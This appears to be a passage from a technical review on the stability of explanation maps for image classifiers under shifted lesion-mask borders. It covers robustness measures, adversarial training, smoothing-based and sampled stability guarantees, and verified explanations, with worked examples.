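In the earlier interior-and-ring example, a tighter mask cut away half of the ring. The ring's score fell from 0.8 to 0.4, and the classifier's total fell from 1.8 to 1.4. A second lesion has the same starting scores, but the strip that the mask cuts away contributed nothing to the total. The total stays at 1.8, but the map now gives the interior 1.2 and the ring 0.6.

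The table adds up absolute differences between the region scores, assumes that the border moved by two pixels, and sets $\epsilon$ to 0.01.

| | Map and prediction move | Only the map moves |
|---|---|---|
| Interior and ring, before | 1.0 and 0.8 | 1.0 and 0.8 |
| Interior and ring, after | 1.0 and 0.4 | 1.2 and 0.6 |
| Change in the total | 0.4 | 0 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lipschitz estimate, per pixel of border | 0.2 | 0.2 |
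| Relative output stability | 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 | 0.45 / 0.01 = 45 |

The first two measures give the two lesions the same values. Only relative stability distinguishes them, and the gap depends heavily on the floor. With a floor of 0.1, the second lesion's value would be 4.5. A sensible floor is the smallest output change that would matter in practice, chosen before the test.

The published formula compares only images with the same predicted class. With the threshold at 1.5, the first lesion's label flips, so the formula would leave it out. A border test should include such cases, as long as both maps explain the same class.

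Measuring the strip separately also distinguishes the two lesions. In the first, the whole change comes from the part of the ring the mask removed. In the second, the scores change on pixels the classifier received both times.

For the second lesion, it's still unclear whether the explanation method is noisy or the classifier has shifted its reliance from the ring to the interior. Dividing the map's change, 0.45, by the relative change in an internal layer gives a hint. If the layer's values changed by half, the ratio is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, and the model may well have started using different evidence. If they changed by 1%, the ratio is 45, and the method is the more likely cause.

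Removing the interior under each mask and comparing the drops in the model's output gives more direct evidence. If the drops are 1.0 and 1.2, the map correctly reflected a change in the model, but if both are 1.0, only the map changed.

### Comparing maps only when the outputs match

An explanation map can change while the prediction doesn't. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) made imperceptible changes to images that drastically altered the maps but not the predicted labels, and Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) steered maps towards a target they chose.

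Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to how researchers have used such results to judge explanation methods. Two images that look alike to a person may be quite different to the network, and researchers then blame the explanation method for the network's weakness. In one of their examples, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel led to misclassification about half the time. Raising the limit to 0.06 increased the misclassification rate to 85%, though the images still looked much like the original.

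They propose calling two images similar only if the pixels are close and the logit $F_y$ of the predicted class is too:

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(x')| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|x - x'\| \le \rho$$

Their score is the average distance between the original map and the maps of such images. To find the images, they train a small image generator on copies of the original. They then rank explanation methods on a well-trained and a badly trained network for each of three datasets. For chest X-rays, the two networks were 94.5% and 76.5% accurate. Their measure ranked the methods in the same order on both networks for every dataset, while an older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last on one CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the other.

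The idea is good, but the experiments apply it loosely. The example images use a tolerance of 5 logits, which is enough to take a two-class prediction from 99% to 50%. As printed, the generator's penalty disappears only when the logit has dropped by at least $\delta$, so the penalty seems to push the output away from the original instead of keeping it close. A consistent ranking across networks also doesn't prove that the measure isolates the method. A method that always produces small scores would rank well on every network unless the tester first put all the maps on the same scale.

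The idea is easier to apply to borders because no generator is needed. The tester can redraw the mask many times, keep the outlines that change the class's score by less than, say, 0.1, and compare only the maps for those outlines. This would exclude the first lesion in the table and keep the second. If hardly any outlines pass, the classifier itself is sensitive to the border, and there is little reason to blame the explanation method.

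Kiourti and colleagues also found that the more stable methods weren't more faithful. SmoothGrad came second for stability but last on a test of whether the scores predict the effect of removing pixels. Integrated Gradients was among the least stable but did better on that test.

### Can stability belong to the method alone?

Kiourti and colleagues want to measure the explanation method independently of how well the network is trained. Elangovan and Ting argue in their July 2026 position paper that stability is a property of the model and the method together, not of either alone.

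The researchers trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They compared each network's maps after eight rounds of training, when most of the network was still frozen, and after nineteen, when they had let more layers change. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The table shows how much the highlighted areas overlapped between the stages, where 1 is a perfect match.

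| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 was the most stable network when measured with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 was the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Both methods are related to Grad-CAM, so even similar methods can rank networks differently. Only the top two networks changed places, although Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal. ResNet50V2 came last with both methods, which suggests that stability also depends a good deal on the network.

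The experiment also reveals little directly about borders, because the networks changed while the images stayed the same. A faithful map should change if further training led the network to use different evidence. Elangovan and Ting removed the images whose labels changed, but a network can give the same label based on different evidence.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did vary the input, in an example with a simple two-dimensional dataset. LIME and SHAP gave steady explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. Together with the results for LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, this is fairly convincing evidence that a map's stability depends on both the network and the explanation method. A report that "the map is stable to two pixels of border movement" therefore needs to name both.

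### Does a more robust model have better maps?

If an unstable model can cause an unstable map, making the model more robust might fix both. The usual method is adversarial training, which trains the network on images slightly altered to make it fail. Studies of how this affects maps appear to conflict, partly because they measure different things.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, wanted to explain why the gradient maps of robust networks look more like the picture. They define robustness as the smallest change to the image that flips its label, and alignment as how closely the map matches the image. For a linear classifier whose score is the sum of the pixels $x$ times the weights $w$, the gradient map is simply $w$, and the two quantities are equal:

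$$\text{robustness} = \frac{|\langle x, w \rangle|}{\|w\|} = \text{alignment}$$

For an image with two pixel values, 3 and 4, weights of 1 and 0 give a robustness of 3. Weights of 3 and 4 give 25 / 5 = 5, the highest possible value, and a map identical to the image.

This explains why robust models have nicer-looking maps, but it doesn't establish whether those maps are more trustworthy. A linear classifier's gradient is the same for every input, so its gradient map never changes, no matter how easily a small change to the input flips the prediction. The map with weights of 1 and 0 is as stable and accurate as the one that looks like the image.

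In real networks the relationship was weaker. Etmann and colleagues trained networks with different degrees of robustness and found that typical alignment rose with typical robustness on ImageNet, but levelled off on handwritten digits. They also point out that the map's score at a zero-valued pixel adds nothing to alignment, even if the classifier relies on something being absent there. If zero means black, alignment would be a poor way to discover that a classifier relies on the black area around a masked lesion.

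### Robust predictions with manipulable maps

In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how well explanation maps resist manipulation. They altered an image slightly to make its map resemble the map of a different image. They considered the explanation more robust the farther the altered image's map remained from that target.

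They also tried adversarial training with an added term that either rewards or penalises maps for staying the same under random noise. The table shows the results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with squared distances in units of $10^{-7}$. The last column is derived from the two before it.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Distance before | Distance after | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
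| Ordinary | 0% | 10.4 | 6.2 | 40% |
| Adversarial | 35.1% | 16.9 | 6.9 | 59% |
| Adversarial, steady maps rewarded | 35.3% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 64% |
| Adversarial, steady maps penalised | 34.9% | 19.0 | 7.6 | 60% |

The last three networks resisted attacks on their predictions almost equally well, but their final distances differ by a factor of six. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness aren't inherently linked, whereas *SAFARI* reported a strong correlation between them.

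However, the network that learned to keep its maps steady ranks as the least robust. This is probably because the easiest way to keep maps steady is to shrink all their scores, which also brings the maps closer together. The attack closed about the same share of the distance for all three networks. Chen and colleagues suspect that the differences come from how far apart the maps were at the start.

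Their results show that training can change the maps a lot without changing how robust the predictions are. They are weaker evidence about whether a map stays the same when the image barely changes. They don't contradict Etmann and colleagues, since a map can resemble the picture and still be easy to manipulate.

### Steadier under noise, less steady per logit

In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues tested stability more directly. They trained networks on three sets of small or medium-sized images, with and without adversarial training, and added random noise that didn't change the predicted class. The maps of the adversarially trained networks changed less. But their scores for relative output stability, where higher is worse, rose on all three datasets for both plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. For plain gradients, the score rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on pictures of clothing, from 2.33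 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

Bhusal and colleagues take this to mean that maps can fluctuate even when the logits barely change. That may be right, but the ratio can also get worse when the map gets steadier. Suppose the same noise changes an ordinary network's map by 40% and its logits by 0.2, which gives a ratio of 2. If it changes a robust network's map by only 30% and its logits by 0.1, the ratio rises to 3, because the change in the logits is half as large while the change in the map is only a quarter smaller.

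Adversarial training also made the maps sparser, with more scores near zero. Relative stability divides each change by the original score, so a small change to a near-zero score has a large effect on the result. For these reasons, anyone using the ratio for border changes should report its numerator and denominator separately.

To counter the effect, Bhusal and colleagues added a block to the network that slightly blurs its early feature maps. This lowered the ratio again for plain gradients, to 11.77, 2.54 and 2.77, and made the explanation maps steadier under noise. The maps showed no consistent loss of faithfulness in a removal test that used ROAD's fill.

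Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision then rated maps from all three kinds of network, without being told which was which. They scored each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information and whether it made them trust the classification.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
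| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

The students clearly preferred the maps of the robust networks, and the cleaner maps raised their trust in those networks. But on the two datasets in the study, the robust networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary, unattacked images than the network the students trusted least.

*EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) also found that robust networks can produce more plausible maps without being more explainable in general. Its test adds a faint copy of the map to the image and measures how far accuracy falls, on the theory that adding a faithful map disturbs the pixels that matter. For a gradient map, this is close to a standard adversarial attack, which a robust network should resist. A small drop in accuracy could therefore reflect the network's robustness rather than a fault in its maps.

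### Why robustness to noise may not help with borders

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) tested whether robust classifiers also have steadier maps when the explanation method removes whole regions. It compared ordinary versions of two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, with robust (adversarially trained) versions on 1,735 photographs that all four models classified correctly. The robust versions were much less accurate on ImageNet overall, at 51% compared with 69% for GoogLeNet and 56% compared with 76% for ResNet-50.

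Robust training made plain gradient maps much more stable. When Bansal and colleagues added noise to the photographs, the rank correlation between the maps before and after was about 36 times higher for the robust networks than for the standard ones.

A test of LIME kept the photograph the same and changed only the random seed. On a measure of visual similarity, the robust networks' maps agreed better across seeds, scoring 0.71 and 0.67 compared with 0.59 and 0.56 for the non-robust networks. The other two measures, one of which was rank correlation, showed no significant difference. Using 150 superpixels instead of 50 didn't help either.

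Their explanation is that the robust networks had learned to ignore small changes to individual pixels, but not the loss of a patch or superpixel. Occlusion gave similar results. When the size of the grey square varied between 5 and 53 pixels, ResNet-50's maps were less consistent for the robust version (0.69) than for the ordinary one (0.82), while GoogLeNet's were slightly more consistent for the robust version.

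Moving a mask's border is more like removing a patch than like adding faint noise. Take a round lesion with a radius of 50 pixels and a mask that moves inwards by two. About 616 pixels turn black. If each had a brightness of 120 out of 255 in all three colour channels, the total size of the change is

$$\sqrt{3 \times 616} \times \frac{120}{255} \approx 20$$

on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Bansal and colleagues trained their robust GoogLeNet against changes of up to 3. A two-pixel border shift is therefore nearly seven times larger than anything that training prepared the network for, even though most people would hardly notice it. A classifier's robustness to noise is a poor reason to expect it to tolerate a redrawn outline.

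One of their experiments did move a border slightly, though it was the border of the square used to occlude part of the image. They changed the square's width from 53 pixels to 52 and 54. The maps looked nearly the same, with similarities of 0.92 and 0.96 for the ordinary networks and 0.99 for both robust ones. But individual maps varied much more in how well they located the object. GoogLeNet's average localization error was 0.35, and the error for a single photograph typically varied by 0.09, compared with 0.04 for the robust version.

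Robust training did seem to help here. The photograph didn't change, so the prediction being explained stayed the same, and the result doesn't show what happens when the classifier's own input mask moves.

On a test that restores the top-ranked pixels first, changing the number of superpixels caused about 130 times as much variation in LIME's results as changing the random seed. This ratio exaggerates the difference for any single map, because Bansal and colleagues averaged over all the photographs before comparing. Averaging largely cancels the random variation from the seed, but it is less likely to cancel the effect of changing the number of superpixels, which redraws the borders in every photograph.

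### Moving the border and recording both

No published study appears to have moved the border of a classifier's input mask in small steps and recorded both the prediction and the map at each step. Spagnolo and colleagues used steps of about a millimetre, but they tracked the scores of a segmentation network. Sourget and colleagues enlarged their masks and tracked the AUC.

Jiao and colleagues measured both map stability and accuracy, but for image changes such as flips rather than small shifts in region borders. They trained networks to rely on the same parts of an object before and after the change, identifying those parts as regions whose removal affects the output. On 100 ImageNet classes, this raised their measure of map stability from 0.14 to 0.27 for a vision transformer. On the full set of classes, it raised the accuracy of two convolutional networks on transformed images by only 0.55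 and 0.33 percentage points. They warn that training on unfaithful maps can make the maps agree while the network still computes its predictions in different ways.

The missing experiment wouldn't be difficult to run on a single classifier:

1. Move the border from three pixels inside the original outline to three pixels outside it, one pixel at a time, and keep the fill and crop fixed.
2. At each step, record the logit difference for one class and make a map for that class with two unrelated methods, such as plain gradients and occlusion.
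3. Run any method that involves chance several times on the original mask, to learn how much its map varies when nothing has changed.
4. Compare the maps on the pixels that are visible at every step.
5. Repeat everything with a second copy of the network, trained in the same way from a different random start.

If the logit difference and both maps change sharply when the mask border moves from one pixel inside the outline to two, the model is probably responding to something in that strip or to the new position of the edge. If only the gradient map changes, the gradient method is the more likely cause, because the gradient can jump where the output doesn't. If both maps change but the logit difference stays the same, the network may be using different evidence, and ablating the newly highlighted region under both masks would help confirm this. If the second copy of the network changes at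 the same step, the cause is probably the images or the masks rather than one unlucky training run.

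## Guaranteeing that a prediction survives changes to the mask

Redrawing a mask a few times tests the classifier only on those outlines, so its prediction could still change for another one. Some researchers therefore try to prove that a prediction holds for every mask within a certain distance of the original.

### Treating the explanation as a mask

In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) turn an explanation map into a mask by keeping the highest-scoring quarter of the image and blacking out the rest, then check whether the classifier still predicts the same class. In one example, a vision transformer recognised a goldfish from the quarter of the photograph that SHAP ranked highest. When they uncovered one more patch, 28 by 28 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, the prediction changed to "axolotl", a kind of salamander.

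They define four properties of such a mask:

- **Consistency:** the visible patches alone give the same class as the full image.
- **Stability:** the class stays the same whichever other patches one uncovers, in any number and combination.
- **Incremental stability with radius $r$:** the class stays the same when one uncovers up to $r$ more patches.
- **Decremental stability with radius $r$:** the full image gives the same class as the mask, and still does after one covers up to $r$ patches outside the mask.

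The same definitions work for a lesion mask that prepares a classifier's input, since loosening its outline also uncovers more of the picture.

Full stability is usually impossible to check by trying every mask. If 16 of 64 patches are visible, there are $2^{48}$ (about 280 trillion) ways to uncover any number of the other 48.

The requirement is also very demanding. The rest of an image can contain evidence against the prediction, although Xue and colleagues argue that uncovering more of the image should strengthen the evidence for it. Suppose a classifier adds up scores and predicts "malignant" if the total is positive. Four patches add 0.5 each, ten add 0.3 each and ten subtract 0.3 each, so the full image scores 2.0. A mask showing only the top four patches also scores 2.0. If the ten negative patches are then uncovered as well, but not the other positive ones, the score falls to −1.0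 and the prediction flips, even though the map ranked every patch correctly. An unstable mask therefore does not prove that the map is unfaithful.

### How multiplicative smoothing works

To get a guarantee without trying every mask, Xue and colleagues change the classifier. Their method, multiplicative smoothing, has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the masked image. In each copy, keep every visible patch with probability $\lambda$ and black it out otherwise.
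2. Run the original classifier on each copy.
3. Average the class probabilities. The average is the output of the new, smoothed classifier.

Uncovering one more patch can affect a copy only if the random draw keeps that patch, which happens with probability $\lambda$. In any copy, a class's probability can change by at most 1, so its average over the copies changes by at most $\lambda$. Uncovering $r$ patches changes the average by at most $r\lambda$.

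Let $g_A$ be the smoothed probability of the predicted class and $g_B$ that of the runner-up. In the worst case, $g_A$ falls by $r\lambda$ while $g_B$ rises by $r\lambda$. The runner-up can't overtake as long as $2r\lambda \le g_A - g_B$, so the guaranteed radius is

$$r = \frac{g_A - g_B}{2\lambda}$$

Suppose the two probabilities are 0.70 and 0.20. With $\lambda = 1/4$, the radius is $0.50 / 0.50 = 1$ patch. At worst, adding one patch could lower 0.70 to 0.45 and raise 0.20 to 0.45, which is a tie. With $\lambda = 1/8$, the radius is $0.50 / 0.25 = 2$ patches. The gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed $1/(2\lambda)$, which is 2 patches for $\lambda = 1/4$ and 4 for $\lambda = 1/8$.

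The smaller $\lambda$ may also shrink the gap, because the original classifier then receives less of the image. If the mask shows 16 patches and $\lambda$ is 1/8, each copy contains only two of them on average.

Averaging over every possible masked copy of a 64-patch image would take $2^{64}$ runs. Xue and colleagues reduce this to 64 by linking the random draws. They give each patch a fixed number between 0 and 1, then add the same random shift to all of them, wrapping around at 1. A patch stays visible if its result is at most $\lambda$. There are only 64 possible shifts, and the proof still holds because it only requires that each patch stay visible with probability $\lambda$.

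### How many patches does a border shift change?

A radius of one or two patches is very small compared with a border shift. For example, growing a mask of four by four patches by one patch on every side makes it six by six, which adds 20 patches.

| Change to a 4 × 4 block | Patches added | Patches removed | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow one side by one patch | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Grow every side by one patch | 20 | 0 | 20 |
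| Shrink every side by one patch | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Shift sideways by one patch | 4 | 4 | 8 |

With the probabilities above, a guarantee for 20 patches would need $\lambda = 1/80$. Even copies of the full image would then contain less than one patch on average.

The table includes the last two rows because the bound applies to removing patches from the mask as well as adding them. The limit on how much the smoothed probabilities can change is the same whether a patch is covered or uncovered. Xue and colleagues point out that their proof therefore covers smaller masks, although their definition of stability only considers added patches. This is useful for a lesion mask because a tighter outline can remove the evidence that a prediction depends on. But the radius is the same, so shrinking the block by one patch on every side is also far outside the guarantee.

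Shifting the border by one patch in this grid moves it 28 pixels, much more than two experts would usually disagree by. Smaller patches don't help, because even a small shift then changes many of them. If the patches were two pixels wide, the same block would measure 56 by 56 patches, and growing it by two pixels on every side would add 228 patches.

A better option may be to treat the whole uncertain strip around the border as one patch. The proof allows groups of pixels of any size, so adding the strip would count as a single change, and a radius of 1 would cover it. This would guarantee the prediction only when the entire strip appears or disappears, not when an outline cuts through it. The tester would also have to use the same groups for both outlines, because different groups define a different smoothed classifier. Xue and colleagues didn't test groups like this.

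### What smoothing costs

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so relying on it means using that classifier's predictions, which are less accurate than the original's. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 on images with randomly blacked-out patches, then tested them on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell as $\lambda$ decreased, especially for ResNet-50, which fits the earlier evidence that transformers are more robust to missing patches.

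Even with heavy smoothing, most explanations got no useful guarantee. DebugML's *multiplicative smoothing*, a blog post by the same researchers, reports that with $\lambda$ = 1/8, about 20% of images had a SHAP mask that was both consistent and incrementally stable to at least 1% of the image. One percent of 64 patches is less than one patch, so at most about 20% of the masks were consistent and had a guarantee covering even one added patch.

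The smoothed classifiers are probably more stable than these guarantees show. When Xue and colleagues searched for added patches that would flip a prediction, the radius they measured was often as large as half the image. A failed search doesn't prove that no such patches exist, but the gap between the measured radius and the guaranteed one suggests that the guarantees are very conservative.

### Soft stability

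A weaker guarantee can cover larger changes. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, ask how often the prediction stays the same when one uncovers random patches. Their stability rate is

$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r}\left[f(x \odot \alpha') \text{ and } f(x \odot \alpha) \text{ give the same class}\right]$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the image, $\alpha$ the explanation's mask and $\Delta_r$ the set of all masks that add up to $r$ patches to it. Each mask in the set is equally likely. A rate of 1 means that the mask is incrementally stable with radius $r$.

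To estimate the rate, the tester draws $N$ masks from the set, runs the classifier on each, and counts how many leave the class unchanged. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Jin and colleagues set both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 0.1, which requires 150 masks. If the class stays the same for 141 of them, the estimate is 0.94, and the tester can be 90% confident that the true rate is at least 0.84. The number of masks doesn't depend on the size of the image or the network, and the method works on the original classifier without smoothing.

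The test used ImageNet photographs divided into 196 patches, again keeping the top quarter. LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and all of them beat a random choice of patches. The sampled guarantees remained informative when many patches were added, while those from multiplicative smoothing did not.

But the two kinds of guarantee aren't equivalent. Jin and colleagues also use sampling to certify hard stability, which Xue and colleagues call incremental stability. If the class stays the same for all the sampled masks, the tester can be 90% confident that at most 10% of the possible additions flip it. This doesn't rule out a flip, whereas the proof for multiplicative smoothing does within its small radius.

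Mild smoothing raised the stability rates, most clearly for convolutional networks, and had little effect on accuracy when $\lambda$ was at least 1/2. Jin and colleagues prove that smoothing multiplies the gap between 1 and their lower bound on the stability rate by $\lambda$. For example, a bound of 0.80 becomes 0.90 when $\lambda$ is 1/2. The result assumes that smoothing leaves the prediction equally far from the decision boundary, which may not be true.

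### Random patches and moved borders

A high stability rate is weak evidence that a prediction will survive a moved border. In a grid of 196 patches, the top quarter contains 49, which could form a seven-by-seven block. Growing the block by one patch on every side adds a ring of 32. That ring is only one of more than $10^{32}$ ways to choose 32 of the 147 hidden patches, so a sample of 150 will almost certainly miss it. The true stability rate would be practically 1 even if adding the ring always flipped the prediction.

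The ring also uncovers a continuous piece of the image, such as the whole rim of a lesion, while random patches show fragments from all over the image. Random patches could understate the risk if the classifier needs the whole rim to recognise an irregular border. They could also overstate it, because scattered squares create many false edges.

The formula for $N$ works for any set of masks that the tester can sample independently. Instead of adding random patches, the tester can randomly displace the lesion's outline 150 times, by about as much as experts disagree, and calculate how often the class stays the same. That fraction is one minus the flip rate for the image, with a known margin of error. A margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence would require 738 outlines. The result still depends on how realistic the random outlines are.

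### Verified explanations

Other methods use software that can prove facts about a network's output for a whole range of inputs. One common technique starts with the lowest and highest values each pixel could take, then calculates the range of every value in the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no change within the input range can flip the prediction.

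Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) use this technique to build explanation maps in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*. Their method, EVA, first calculates an upper limit on how far another class could lead the predicted class if every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$. It then repeats the calculation with one region held fixed. The region's score is the difference between the two limits. For example, if the limit is 3 when every pixel may change and 1 when the lesion stays fixed, the lesion's score is 2.

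EVA examines the entire range of changes without sampling, but its scores aren't exact. Both limits may exceed the true values by different amounts, so their difference can be too high or too low. The guarantee also holds only for the small networks that Fel and colleagues trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. For VGG-16, a much larger network trained on ImageNet, they estimated the ranges in the earlier layers by sampling and verified only the last part of the network, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

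*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) looks for a set of pixels that is enough to determine the prediction. It goes through the image one pixel at a time and uses a verification program to check whether that pixel and all those already released can change together by up to $\varepsilon$ without changing the class. If they can, VeriX releases the pixel. If not, the pixel becomes part of the explanation, and the program produces an altered image that the classifier assigns to a different class. Once every pixel has been checked, the prediction is guaranteed to hold for any change of up to $\varepsilon$ in the released pixels.

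| | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 28 × 28 | 32 × 32 |
| Hidden layers | Two, with 10 neurons each | Two small convolutional layers and one with 20 neurons |
| Largest change per pixel | 5% | 0.5% |
| Average explanation | 181 pixels | 357 pixels |
| Average time | 175 seconds | 854 seconds |

Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX to larger networks, using a faster program that sometimes can't determine whether a change could alter the prediction. When that happens, VeriX keeps the pixel in the explanation, so the guarantee still holds but the explanation may be larger than necessary. Explaining each image took almost two and a half hours for a traffic-sign network with about 106,000 activation units.

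The explanation also depends on the order in which VeriX visits the pixels. For the digits, starting with the pixels that affected the output least gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. Both explanations have the same guarantee, so it can't show which is better.

These changes are much smaller than the changes from moving a mask. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, 5% is about 13 levels and 0.5% is about one, while blacking out a pixel with a brightness of 120 changes it by 120 levels.

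Verification could still suit border shifts, because only the strip of pixels that the border might cross has to vary. A tester could let each pixel in the strip take any value between its own brightness and black, and hold the rest of the image fixed. A proof that the prediction stays the same for all these values would cover every outline within the strip, including jagged ones. Neither team tried this, and it would probably work only for a small network or a thin strip.

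### Can one certify the map itself?

A guarantee that the prediction holds doesn't mean the explanation map would stay the same if recomputed. Xue and colleagues keep the explanation fixed and test the prediction, so a new map made after uncovering a patch could look quite different.

In August 2026, *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* proposed certifying the map separately from the prediction. The method measures how faithful and stable the maps are on a set of calibration examples, then uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns such measurements into limits for new cases. It certifies the conditions under which faithfulness stays above one chosen threshold and instability stays below another. The method needs no bound on how sharply the network's output can change, so it avoids a major obstacle to proofs about large networks. In a test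 on a deep network, the stability certificate weakened as conditions got worse.

This is a promising approach to the right problem, but a conformal limit holds only if new cases resemble the calibration examples, so a certificate based on one hospital's lesion masks might not apply to another's. The certificate also depends on how one measures faithfulness. Where gradients are unstable, the paper suggests measuring agreement with expert annotations instead, but that would certify that a map is plausible rather than faithful.

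### What a guarantee can't show

A classifier that labels every image "benign" would pass all of these tests of prediction stability, because its output doesn't depend on the image, however the mask changes.

A useful classifier can also be stable for the wrong reason. Suppose a network recognises scanned invoices by a printed identification code. A mask that shows only the code could be consistent, and uncovering the rest of the page might never change the class. The guarantee would be correct and the map faithful, but the network would still fail on invoices without the code. Someone has to judge separately whether the visible region contains the right evidence.

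A guarantee also doesn't make a masked image a fair test. Xue et al. and Jin et al. both black out the hidden patches, so missingness bias can affect their results. If black patches push a classifier towards "benign", a benign prediction may look very stable partly because so much of the image is black. Fine-tuning on masked images can reduce this bias, but the guarantee then applies to the fine-tuned classifier, not the original.
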